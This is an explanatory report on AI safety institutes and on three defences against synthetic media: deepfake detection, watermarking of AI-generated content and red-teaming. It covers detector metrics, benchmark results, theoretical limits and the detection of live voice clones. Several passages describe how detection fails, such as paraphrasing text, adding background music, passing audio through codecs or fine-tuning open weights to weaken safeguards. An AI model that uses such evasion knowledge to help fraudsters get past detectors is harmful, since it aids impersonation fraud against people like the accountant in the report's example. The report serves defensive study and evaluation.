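# Deepfake detection, watermarking of AI-generated content and red-teaming of models: how they work, where they fail, and how AI safety institutes use them

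## What AI safety institutes are, and the three techniques

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom set up the first one in November 2023, and about a dozen other governments have since founded or announced similar bodies. Several of these institutes work on deepfake detection, ways of marking AI-generated content, and red-teaming. Deepfakes are synthetic images, audio or video that falsely appear to show a real person, place or event. Marking content lets software recognise it later, for example with a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the content. Red-teaming means attacking an AI system, under agreed rules, to find out how someone could make it do what it should not.

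### What an institute can and cannot do

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. They found that these are technical government bodies with no regulatory powers and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. Most of the institutes' work is evaluation. Staff test a model to learn what it can do, for instance whether it would help someone attack a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and they test its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful output. The institutes also do research, help with technical standards, and cooperate with companies and foreign governments.

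*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, states that "The Institute is not a regulator". The government disclaimed responsibility for decisions to release a model, and it did not intend the institute's tests to designate any system as "safe". This was partly because the tests may miss the limits of what a model can do and cannot always show that its safeguards work.

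Under voluntary agreements, the large developers let the British institute test models before release. Its testers report their findings to the company, which decides what to fix. Because the agreements are voluntary, developers can withhold models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan had told Reuters in August that the government would consider a law requiring tests before release if it needed one, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

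The American institute has no more authority than the British one. When the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the order came from the Commerce Department, of which the institute is a small part. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the institute had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

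The European Union's AI Office is the exception because it does much of what an institute does but also enforces the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

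Whether an institute is better off without such powers is disputed. Araujo and colleagues argue that doing without them has spared the institutes bureaucracy and political complications. But it also leaves them dependent on the companies. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper about spotting loss of control over AI, raises concerns about regulatory capture, where a public body comes to serve the industry it watches, and about less willingness to enforce rules. In practice, an institute can show that a deepfake detector or a safeguard fails, but someone else has to act on the finding.

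### From one institute to a network

The British institute began as a taskforce, announced by the government in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made it a permanent body on 2 November 2023, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as the first of its kind in the world. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Singapore gave the job to an existing research body, its Digital Trust Centre. South Korea introduced its institute around the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*

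Canada announced an institute in November 2024, Australia in November 2025 and Malaysia in July 2026. Germany's National Security Council has decided to create one, which the industry group Bitkom describes as explicitly modelled on the British institute, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. A New York Times report of May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, also lists China, France and India among the countries with similar bodies. The institutes vary widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the British one has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The American one gets $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

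In Seoul, governments agreed to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The meeting covered three topics: risks from synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered, including deepfakes), the testing of large models, and risk assessment. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, lists these topics in its fact sheet on the network's launch (2024).

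In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The network has also dropped "safety" from its title. "AI safety institute" is still the most convenient name for the whole group.

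### Three questions about a cloned voice

Suppose an accountant receives a voice message in which the company's director asks for an urgent payment to a new supplier. The director never recorded it. A fraudster made it by feeding public recordings of the director into a voice-cloning program, which turns typed text into speech in a chosen person's voice. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) lists fraud by impersonation among the main harms of synthetic content.

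Content-based detection examines the recording itself. Software looks for traces that voice-cloning programs tend to leave and returns a score for how likely the sound is to be synthetic. The main advantage is that this needs nobody's cooperation, so the accountant's security team can check the recording whatever program the fraudster used. A high score may arrive in time to stop the payment. But the score is only a probability, it doesn't show who made the recording, and the detector may miss sound from a program unlike those it was trained on. Somebody also has to think of running the check, and it would not catch a good human mimic, who could deceive the accountant just as badly. The members of the network note that critics call such after-the-fact detection reactive and inaccurate, and that people without training may find its results hard to interpret.

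*Did its maker leave a signal?* Answering this depends on marking, which attaches a machine-readable signal of AI origin to content when someone generates it. The signal can be a watermark in the sound, which a detector with the right key can find, or signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of origin and edits that travels with the file. OpenAI uses both and has extended them to audio, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If the fraudster had used a service that marks its output, and the mark had survived the trip through the messaging app, a check would have given the accountant a much firmer answer than a deepfake detector's guess, and perhaps the name of the service. Investigators could then have asked that service for the customer's account.

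If the fraudster uses a program that leaves no mark, the check finds nothing. It also finds nothing if the recording is genuine, or if a clone was marked but has lost its mark, which the network says can happen after minor and apparently harmless changes to the file. So a mark can help to show that a recording is synthetic, but without one the accountant still can't tell whether the recording is genuine.

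Marking differs from labelling, which means adding a notice of AI origin that people can see or hear. Since August 2026, EU law has required the company that supplies a generator to embed a machine-readable mark, and whoever uses AI to publish a deepfake to tell the audience. A fraudster will not label a deepfake, but a messaging app that reads marks might have helped the accountant by showing the words "AI-generated" beside the message, even if nobody suspected it. That only works if the cloning service marks its output and the app looks for the mark.

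Red-teamers test whether the program can be made to misbehave, and they never see the message. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines red-teaming as a dedicated person or team actively seeking vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse. Here, a team would have tried before release to get the program to imitate a real person without that person's consent. If the team had succeeded, the developer could have closed the gap, and the director's fake message might never have been made. Neither of the other two techniques could have prevented the recording.

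Red-teaming does not help an accountant judge a suspicious message, and it protects nobody from a program that was never tested. Where the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, a fraudster can download the model and train it further. The network's members cite early research in which even small and seemingly harmless extra training weakened a model's safeguards. When a red team fails to get past a model's safeguards, it has shown only that its own attempts failed.

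Detection and marking deal with content that is already circulating, while red-teaming deals with the system that produces it. Their gaps overlap. A fraudster who runs an untested, unmarked program at home avoids both red-teaming and marking, which leaves the accountant with only a detector. Calling the director back on a known number protects the accountant better than any of the three techniques. The network's members concluded in 2025 that no single technique reliably protects against synthetic content that people fail to recognise.

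### How to read a detector's score

A deepfake detector gives each recording a score, for example from 0 to 1, and flags the recording if its score is above a threshold that the user picks. Testers measure how well the detector performs at that threshold by running it on recordings whose origin they already know. The true positive rate is the share of synthetic recordings that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine recordings that it flags. Watermark detectors also compare a score with a threshold, so the same terms apply to them.

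Here is an invented test with 100 cloned voice messages and 1,000 genuine ones.

| Threshold | Cloned messages flagged (of 100) | Genuine messages flagged (of 1,000) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 50 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 97 | 300 | 97% | 30% |

Every row shows the same detector at a different threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 catches 37 more clones but raises 290 more false alarms. The best threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. A finance department that can settle a doubt with a short phone call may accept 0.5, while a newspaper about to declare a politician's recording fake would want 0.9 or higher.

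Researchers often use two summary figures to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. One is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores above a randomly chosen genuine item. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The invented test has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of one clone and one genuine message. If two scores between the same two thresholds count as a tie, and a tie counts as half a win, the clone wins 95,000 of these pairs, so the AUC is 0.95. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

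The other figure is the equal error rate, which is common in work on fake speech. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. In the table that happens at 0.5, where the detector misses 10 of the 100 clones and wrongly flags 100 of the 1,000 genuine messages, so the equal error rate is 10%. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

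Either figure can make a detector look better than it is. This detector has an AUC of 0.95, but a user who can tolerate only one false alarm per 100 genuine messages has to set the threshold at 0.9 and will miss 40 of every 100 clones. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would choose.

Fakes are also much rarer in ordinary life than in tests. Suppose the accountant's company receives 10,000 voice messages in a year and 10 of them are clones. At the strict threshold of 0.9, the detector catches 6 of the clones but also flags about 100 messages from real colleagues, so roughly 17 of every 18 alarms are false.

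## How deepfake detectors work and how accurate they are

Content-based detectors for sound, images and video all arrive at their scores in roughly the same way. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, built a deliberately simple detector of fake speech, which makes the steps easy to follow. The director's suspicious voice message would pass through it like this:

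1. The software converts the message to a single channel with 16,000 samples per second and keeps four seconds of it.
2. A neural network called XLS-R turns the sound into features, which are lists of numbers that describe each short stretch of speech. The software averages them into one list for the whole clip.
3. A classifier multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results.
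4. A formula converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
5. The software raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold.

XLS-R is a self-supervised model, meaning that it learned the general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. Only the weights in step 3 come from examples of fakes. Pagon and colleagues chose the weights that best separated 2,580 genuine recordings from 22,800 fake ones.

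On ASVspoof 2019, a standard test of fake speech, the best version of the method had an equal error rate of 4.78%, close to the 4.04% of the best specialised system it was compared with. On 84 newer English-language speech generators, the method flagged an average of 89% of each generator's output, ranging from 100% for several programs to 39% for DeepGram, a commercial service. The newer collection contained only fakes, so the test did not measure how often the method flags real speech as fake.

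To score a video, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, scored 32 evenly spaced frames from each clip and averaged the results. Detectors that compete for accuracy also use much larger networks and train the whole network on fakes. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, describe an entry from Ant International that combines two networks of 7 billion parameters each. The team trained them on about a million images and added blurred, compressed and otherwise damaged copies so that the detector would handle images as they appear online. It processes about two images per second on one data-centre chip, too slow to check every frame of a live call.

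### The traces that detectors measure

A face swap pastes a generated face onto a genuine photograph, which can leave small mismatches in colour, sharpness or noise at the seam. Detectors can be trained to spot seams using genuine photos blended with slightly altered copies of themselves, which contain a seam but no traces of a particular generator. According to the survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), training on these self-blended images generally raises AUC by several percentage points on unfamiliar collections of fakes. This training should help less with images generated whole, which have no seam.

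Wholly synthetic images can have frequency patterns instead. Many generators enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full-sized picture, which can leave a faint regular texture, like a checkerboard too fine to see. Splitting the image mathematically into coarse and fine detail makes the texture stand out. But shrinking or compressing a picture destroys fine detail first, and most pictures online have been both shrunk and compressed.

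Frame-based video detectors judge each frame separately, while temporal detectors also measure how the picture changes from one frame to the next. If the clip has sound, software can check whether the lips match the words. But in *BabelFake* (2026), a test of detectors that use both picture and sound, accuracy fell substantially when the fake kept the original audio, presumably because the genuine audio was evidence that the clip was real.

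Some speech detectors measure how the energy at each pitch changes over time, some work directly on the sound wave, and many now use self-supervised features like those above. Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *RADAR Challenge 2026*, on a competition for speech detectors, that the traces are fragile here too, since audio compression can remove the high-frequency traces of synthesis and echo can blur fine timing.

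Many detectors of AI-written text measure how predictable the wording is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and AI-written text tends to contain words that a model rates as likely. DetectGPT (2023) makes many slightly reworded versions of a passage and checks whether they are less probable than the original. If they are, the passage probably came from a model. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Paraphrasing weakens both kinds of detector. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that when software repeatedly paraphrased AI-written news passages, the AUC of predictability-based detectors fell from 0.965 to 0.252. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank human writing as more suspicious than AI writing.

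A user can also show a picture to a general-purpose chatbot and ask whether it is real. These multimodal language models have no special training in forensics, but they can detect odd lighting or impossible backgrounds and explain their answers in words. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six of them on 50 genuine portraits and 350 synthetic ones from seven generators. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with an average accuracy of 79%, against 65% for GPT-5 and 58% for the older GPT-4o, so newer models may do better still. Generators have improved too, and on portraits from Google's Gemini 3 the six models averaged 50%, no better than guessing.

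### Detectors meet circulating fakes

Most published accuracy figures come from tests on fakes that researchers made themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that was already circulating. Users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists, flagged it in 2024 as possibly manipulated. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It covers 52 languages, though 79% of it is in English. Seven people sorted the items into genuine and fake by tracing original sources, reading fact-checkers' reports and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out any they could not classify.

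Chandra and colleagues then ran three open detectors for each medium, as released. The table gives the detectors' average AUCs, followed by the best result after retraining on part of the new collection and the best from a commercial product.

| Medium | Open detectors, original tests | Open detectors, circulating material | Best open detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
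| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Detectors that had been near-perfect did little better than chance. Chandra and colleagues report average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their scores for the individual video detectors imply a fall of about 41%. The best commercial products correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images.

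This is a harder test than everyday use, because people mostly submitted items they could not judge themselves. But the audio results may overstate the detectors' accuracy. When the team could not trace a clip's source, it labelled the clip fake only if it heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the labels partly depend on the kind of product being tested.

Released video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces in a scene were fake. Even after retraining, audio detectors were 7% less accurate on languages other than English and 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which a fraudster can add without any technical skill. The drop in accuracy with music was mostly due to missed fakes.

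### Has the gap narrowed?

It has narrowed for detectors whose makers keep retraining them, and hardly at all for those that researchers publish and then leave alone.

In a 2026 study, Shykula and colleagues used seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, to make 2,420 clips of one person speaking in public, and added 271 genuine clips. They tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. The detectors had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, another collection of face manipulations, and between 0.44 and 0.70 on the new clips.

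They then retrained the best of the nine on clips from a single open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on Veo 3.1 and two other commercial generators, none of which had supplied training clips. Much of the failure therefore came from outdated training data. But its AUC on Kling 3.0 stayed at 0.70. Retraining on a different open generator, LTX 2.3, lowered the average AUC from 0.76 to 0.72, so the choice of training clips matters a great deal.

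Speech detectors have made clearer progress. Luong and colleagues gave competitors more than 100,000 recordings in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The fakes came from ten speech generators, five of them commercial. Software added echo, music, sound effects and compression, among other things, to imitate how recordings change in circulation. An open detector trained on 2019 recordings had an equal error rate of 42.6%, not much better than guessing. The best team's rate was 5.10%. The team that did best on an earlier, English-only set with milder distortions had a rate of 1.27% on that set and 5.67% on the final one. Luong and colleagues acknowledge that simulated distortions may not match what real platforms do to sound.

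Language affects a detector's accuracy mainly when the training data lack that language. In *SPADE* (2026), which covers recordings where only some of the words are fake, a model trained on English had an equal error rate of 0.31% in finding the fake parts of English speech and 14.81% for Chinese. A model trained on Chinese did well on Chinese but had an error rate of 29.13% on Japanese. All of these fakes came from the same generator, so the difference came from the language. Similarly, in *BabelFake*, which covers audiovisual fakes, no language was consistently harder for every detector, and the weak spots depended on each detector's design and training data. In a country with many languages, good results in English are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work in the others.

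The lowest error rate comes from Neural Defend, a company that sells detection. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.23% on about 906,000 recordings in 13 languages, with fakes from 31 open-source generators. The test left out commercial voice services because that part of the collection is not public, and there was no official test set for Hindi.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 image detectors on 100 pictures chosen for their difficulty, 79 fake and 21 genuine. Neural Defend's commercial detector came first with an AUC of 0.98, catching about 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 3 of the 21 genuine pictures. Hive, also commercial, had an AUC of 0.90 but caught only 24 of the 79 fakes, because it scored most of them below the standard threshold of 0.5. It raised no false alarms, so a customer could probably catch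 many more fakes by lowering the threshold. Most open detectors did badly, and several did worse than guessing.

Chatbots were mostly cautious about calling the same pictures fake. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 35% of the fakes without a false alarm, and Gemini caught 52% with one false alarm. GLM-5.2 caught 90%, but it also called every genuine picture fake. A detector that always answered "fake" would have been right 79% of the time on this collection, so accuracy alone is a poor guide. The collection had only 21 genuine pictures, too few to measure false alarms precisely.

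Part of the gap comes from shortcuts in the test collections. If the genuine pictures were compressed differently from the fakes, for example, a detector can score well by measuring compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that later analysis found such shortcuts, in compression and resolution, in GenImage, a widely used collection of over a million images. Gushchin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in their competition by matching the fakes to the genuine images in size, shape and compression.

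Pagon and colleagues raise a broader doubt about whether high test scores show forensic skill. Their simple method, which uses features from general-purpose networks, reached an average AUC of 0.885 on a large collection of synthetic video, close to the best specialised detector's 0.898. Since those networks were never trained to detect forgery, a high score on the collection is weak evidence of forensic skill. They also found that a new generator's output is easier to detect when it resembles fakes from the training data more than genuine material, so a test full of such generators can look varied and still be easy. *VIGIL* (2026) arranges its image tests in five levels, from familiar generators up to social media, and existing detectors fell further behind as the levels rose.

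None of these 2026 tests repeats the design of Deepfake-Eval-2024 with newly circulating fakes, so it is still unclear how far the gap has closed outside the laboratory. MediaEval's *Synthetic Images*, a 2026 competition, comes closer for pictures. It tests detectors on images from past disinformation campaigns, using the altered copies found on social media. The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content describes forensic detection as immature.

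### The argument that detection must fail

Retraining a detector works only if generated content still differs from real content in ways the detector can learn. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that this difference will keep shrinking. They wrote about text, but their proof holds for any two sources of content.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much a model's output differs from human writing. For any set of passages, the model has some chance of writing one of them, and so does a person. TV is the largest gap between these two chances over all such sets. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if the two never produce the same passage.

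At a fixed threshold, a detector flags a set of passages, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and synthetic passages. If TV is 0.2, any detector that wrongly flags 1% of human passages can catch at most 21% of synthetic ones.

This also limits the AUC. The best possible curve starts at a true positive rate of TV, rises in step with the false positive rate and stays at 1 once it gets there. The area under it gives the bound:

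AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, that is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55, and catching 90% of synthetic passages with 1% false alarms requires at least 0.89.

The mathematics is not in dispute, but the conclusion also depends on an empirical premise, that TV shrinks as generators improve, and the evidence for that is thinner. Sadasivan and colleagues say that measuring TV for real text is extremely challenging. In one experiment, they invented a small artificial language with known probabilities and found that larger networks imitated it more closely. In another, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. To simplify the calculation, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and looked only at the order in which the groups appeared. The estimated TV fell as the model grew.

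Sorting words into five groups hides most of the differences between texts, so the true distance is probably much larger than the estimate. Four sizes of one old model are also a weak basis for predicting how current models will behave. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, add that people write in such varied ways that a model could hardly match them exactly. The premise is still plausible, especially when someone deliberately trains a model to imitate one person. But a smaller total variation distance only limits how well a detector can perform, and detection becomes impossible only if the distance reaches zero.

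Chakraborty and colleagues accept the bound but argue that it is too narrow, because it applies to one passage at a time and an investigator often has many from the same source. Small differences add up across passages. As a hypothetical example, suppose a certain phrase appears in 60% of a model's posts and 40% of people's posts, and the posts don't otherwise differ. TV is 0.2, so a single post is weak evidence. With 25 posts from one account, flagging the account if more than half contain the phrase catches about 85% of machine accounts and wrongly flags about 15% of human ones. With 101 posts, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

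Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this works whenever TV is above zero. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it. In one of their experiments, the AUC of a simple classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two independent passages instead of one. Longer passages also improved detection, even after paraphrasing, which cut performance by roughly 15%.

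Their reply helps most with a suspected bot account, where an investigator can collect hundreds of posts. It helps less with a long document than the length suggests, because neighbouring sentences resemble each other and the proof then requires more of them. It offers almost no help to the accountant with one short voice message. The proof assumes that everything in the batch came from the same source, so it doesn't hold if a person writes half of the posts. It also assumes an ideal detector that knows exactly how likely a model and a person are to write each passage, which real detectors only approximate.

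### How well people do, and whom text detectors wrongly accuse

Shykula and colleagues also tested human volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, who watched silent five-second clips and marked each as real or fake. They recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of those in two other collections. Shykula and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies in which human accuracy was also near chance.

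The volunteers weren't simply guessing, although the 52.6% is close to what a coin toss would give. They called 24% of the genuine clips fake, so they were about twice as likely to call a clip fake if it really was. This advantage disappeared for one generator, LTX 2.3, when it animated a still from a genuine video. People called those clips fake 25% of the time, about as often as they did real footage. Three of the published detectors had AUCs of about 0.8 on the same clips, so they must have measured something that people could not see.

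People and software therefore make different mistakes, and *BabelFake* reports the same for audiovisual fakes. This suggests that a person with a good detector could do better than either alone. The analysts who labelled Deepfake-Eval-2024 used detectors to help with audio, but never let a detector decide by itself. When their team leader rechecked a tenth of the items, the labels differed for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio clips and 9% of images. Chandra and colleagues infer from this that trained analysts are right at least 90% of the time, although two people who follow the same rules can make the same mistake. The analysts could also look up where an item came from, which a volunteer shown a silent clip cannot do. A detector that is close to chance on a new generator would only give people false confidence.

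A detector's false confidence does the most harm when it wrongly flags a person's writing as machine-generated. Liang and colleagues reported one such bias in their 2023 paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. A likely reason is that the detectors rely on how predictable a text is. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, which makes their sentences easier for a language model to predict, and a detector may take this as a sign of machine writing.

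Changing the threshold does not remove the bias. If a university picks a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of essays by native speakers, the rate for second-language students could be many times higher, and an overall false positive rate would hide the difference. Overall scores in *BabelFake* also hid gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. A student who is wrongly flagged has no simple way to prove they wrote the essay, and Sadasivan and colleagues warn that relying blindly on text detectors can lead to false accusations of plagiarism.

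## Detecting a deepfake during a live call

Suppose the fraudster phones the accountant in the director's cloned voice instead of leaving a message. If a detector identifies the fake only the next morning, the money has already gone. Real-time detection means identifying the fake while someone can still end the call or refuse the request.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose a way to measure this. They call the moment at which the victim could carry out the request the decision point, and compare it with the moment at which the defence steps in:

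decision margin = time of decision point − time of intervention

If the accountant could send the payment four minutes into the call and a warning appears after one minute, the margin is three minutes. If the warning takes five minutes, the margin is minus one minute, and even an accurate warning comes too late to stop the payment. The accountant may also ignore a warning that arrives in time. Ho and colleagues count an attack as prevented only if the victim does not do what the caller wanted.

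The fraudster has to work in real time too. Voice conversion software changes a speaker's voice into someone else's and keeps the words, so the fraudster can just talk. According to *CallShield* (2026), delays of more than 200 milliseconds cause echo and make people talk over each other. *MeanVC* (2025) reports a total delay of about 212 milliseconds on a single processor core, and *RT-VC* (2025) reports 61 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. An awkward pause before each answer is therefore no longer a reliable sign of a cloned voice.

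### A few seconds of compressed speech

At the start of a call, a detector has very little speech to analyze. *Fake-Mamba* (2025) tested a detector on online recordings of public figures. The detector's equal error rate was 9.75% on clips shorter than three seconds, 4.45% on clips of three to four seconds and 2.71% on clips longer than six seconds. A much smaller detector in *RawTFNet* (2025) had an error rate above 10% on clips under two seconds and about 5% on clips of two to four seconds.

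Training on short clips helps. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting*, built a detector for use when a scammer has only said "Hi". Its equal error rate was 3.44% with half a second of speech, 1.50% with one second and 0.36% with two, averaged over clean and damaged recordings. But the test recordings came from the same collections as the training data, so the training data probably included most of the generators used in the test.

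Most of the delay comes from waiting for the caller to say enough, not from computing. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting the company's own product, gives 89 milliseconds per recording for its smaller detector and 1,164 for the slowest rival it lists. Three rivals are faster than Neural Defend's but make 6 to 83 times as many errors. Vendors supplied most of these times. An audiovisual detector in *From Spectrograms to Shallow Speech SSL* (2026) took about 47 milliseconds to process 19 seconds of material.

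A traditional telephone line also removes evidence, because it carries only 8,000 sound samples per second and so cuts off everything above 4,000 hertz, where many traces of synthesis lie. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed to sit in the telephone network. Its equal error rate was 5.05% on speech passed through a simulated telephone line and 1.25% on speech with more of the high frequencies. The two tests used different recordings, so the line explains only part of the gap. Both tests used only generators whose output the detector had been trained on.

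Calls also pass through a codec, software that compresses speech for transmission. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026), a simple detector's equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on codecs missing from its training data. Training on compressed speech fixes much of this. *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated six codecs and several levels of data loss. Compression alone raised the equal error rates of three existing detectors by an average of 5.3 percentage points, but their results stayed stable after retraining on damaged speech.

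For *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent genuine and synthetic speech through seven real calling platforms, instead of simulating them, and recorded what arrived. The table gives equal error rates for a detector trained only on the original files and for the same design trained on matched pairs of original and transmitted speech.

| Speech tested | Trained on original files | Trained on matched pairs |
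|---|---|---|
| Original files | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| After Zoom | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| After WeChat | 13.1% | 7.0% |
| After Telegram | 19.1% | 8.8% |
| After QQ | 20.4% | 6.2% |
| Average of seven platforms | 13.8% | 6.8% |

Background noise absent from the training data (office sounds, rain or echo) raised even the better detector's error rates to between 9% and 13%.

Calling platforms also clean up speech before sending it, which can make genuine callers sound synthetic to a detector. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector flagged 82% of genuine recordings as fake after enhancement software had cleaned them, probably because the software rebuilds the voice with a neural network, as a voice cloner does. This result comes from one detector, but a caller who switches on noise suppression in a busy café could be wrongly flagged too.

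Finally, nobody can recheck a live call before deciding whether it is fake. An analyst with a recording can trace its source or find a cleaner copy, but a live detector can only analyse more of the call. More speech helps, but each new score adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector scored a five-minute call every five seconds, with a false positive rate of 1% each time and independent errors, about 45% of genuine callers would set it off at least once. The real figure would be lower because errors on the same voice tend to repeat. Banerjee and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the scores as the call goes on.

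### Asking the caller to whisper

The person or software receiving a call can ask the caller to do something that is easy for a human but hard for a live deepfake generator, a method called challenge and response. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed it for voice calls, borrowing the idea from the website tests that tell people from bots. A generator that attempts the task should distort the sound enough for software or the listener to notice.

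Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, tested 20 such tasks. They recorded 100 people whispering, singing, speaking with a cupped hand over the mouth, reading foreign words and talking over music, among other things. A voice converter called FreeVC then turned the recordings into 1.6 million fakes. The team gave each recording a degradation score:

score = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

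C is 1 if the recording passes as the requested task and 0 if it doesn't. W measures how much of the wording is lost, from 0 to 1, and R is a predicted naturalness rating out of 5. Suppose a fake turns a whisper into a normal voice, loses 60% of the wording and gets a naturalness rating of 2. Its score is (1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.73.

For ordinary speech, this score separated fakes from genuine recordings with an AUC of only 0.56. The ten best tasks averaged 0.89, with 0.98 for talking over instrumental music and 0.97 for cupping the mouth. Clapping, at 0.51, was barely better than chance. The score is a simple measure, so a trained detector might do better on ordinary speech. The team also made the fakes from recordings, so no impostor had to improvise under pressure.

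On a harder set of recordings, human listeners judged 72.6% correctly. They got 79.4% right when they could see the software's verdict, and 84.5% when the software decided the cases they were unsure about. The software alone was right 87.7% of the time, so leaving people in charge made the results somewhat less accurate.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, ran 108 live video sessions with six volunteers, 72 of them with a face swapped in by one of two public programs. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by random actions such as turning the head or covering an eye. An existing detector had an AUC of 0.878 on the still part and 0.988 on the actions, though some of the gain may come from the extra footage. The complete system missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, a rate that would frustrate many customers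 if a bank used it.

Attackers also took about a second longer to complete an action, partly because the software adds a delay. Response time alone gave an AUC of 0.73, so it can support other evidence but isn't enough by itself.

Better generators make these tasks less useful. Mittal and colleagues found that six of the nine tasks from *Deepfake CAPTCHA* no longer worked against FreeVC, a newer converter than the one in the original test. Covering part of the face, a natural way to expose a face swap, lowered the detector's AUC from 0.910 to 0.840 against FaceFusion, one of the programs that Firc and colleagues tested. They had turned on a feature that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face, which may explain the result.

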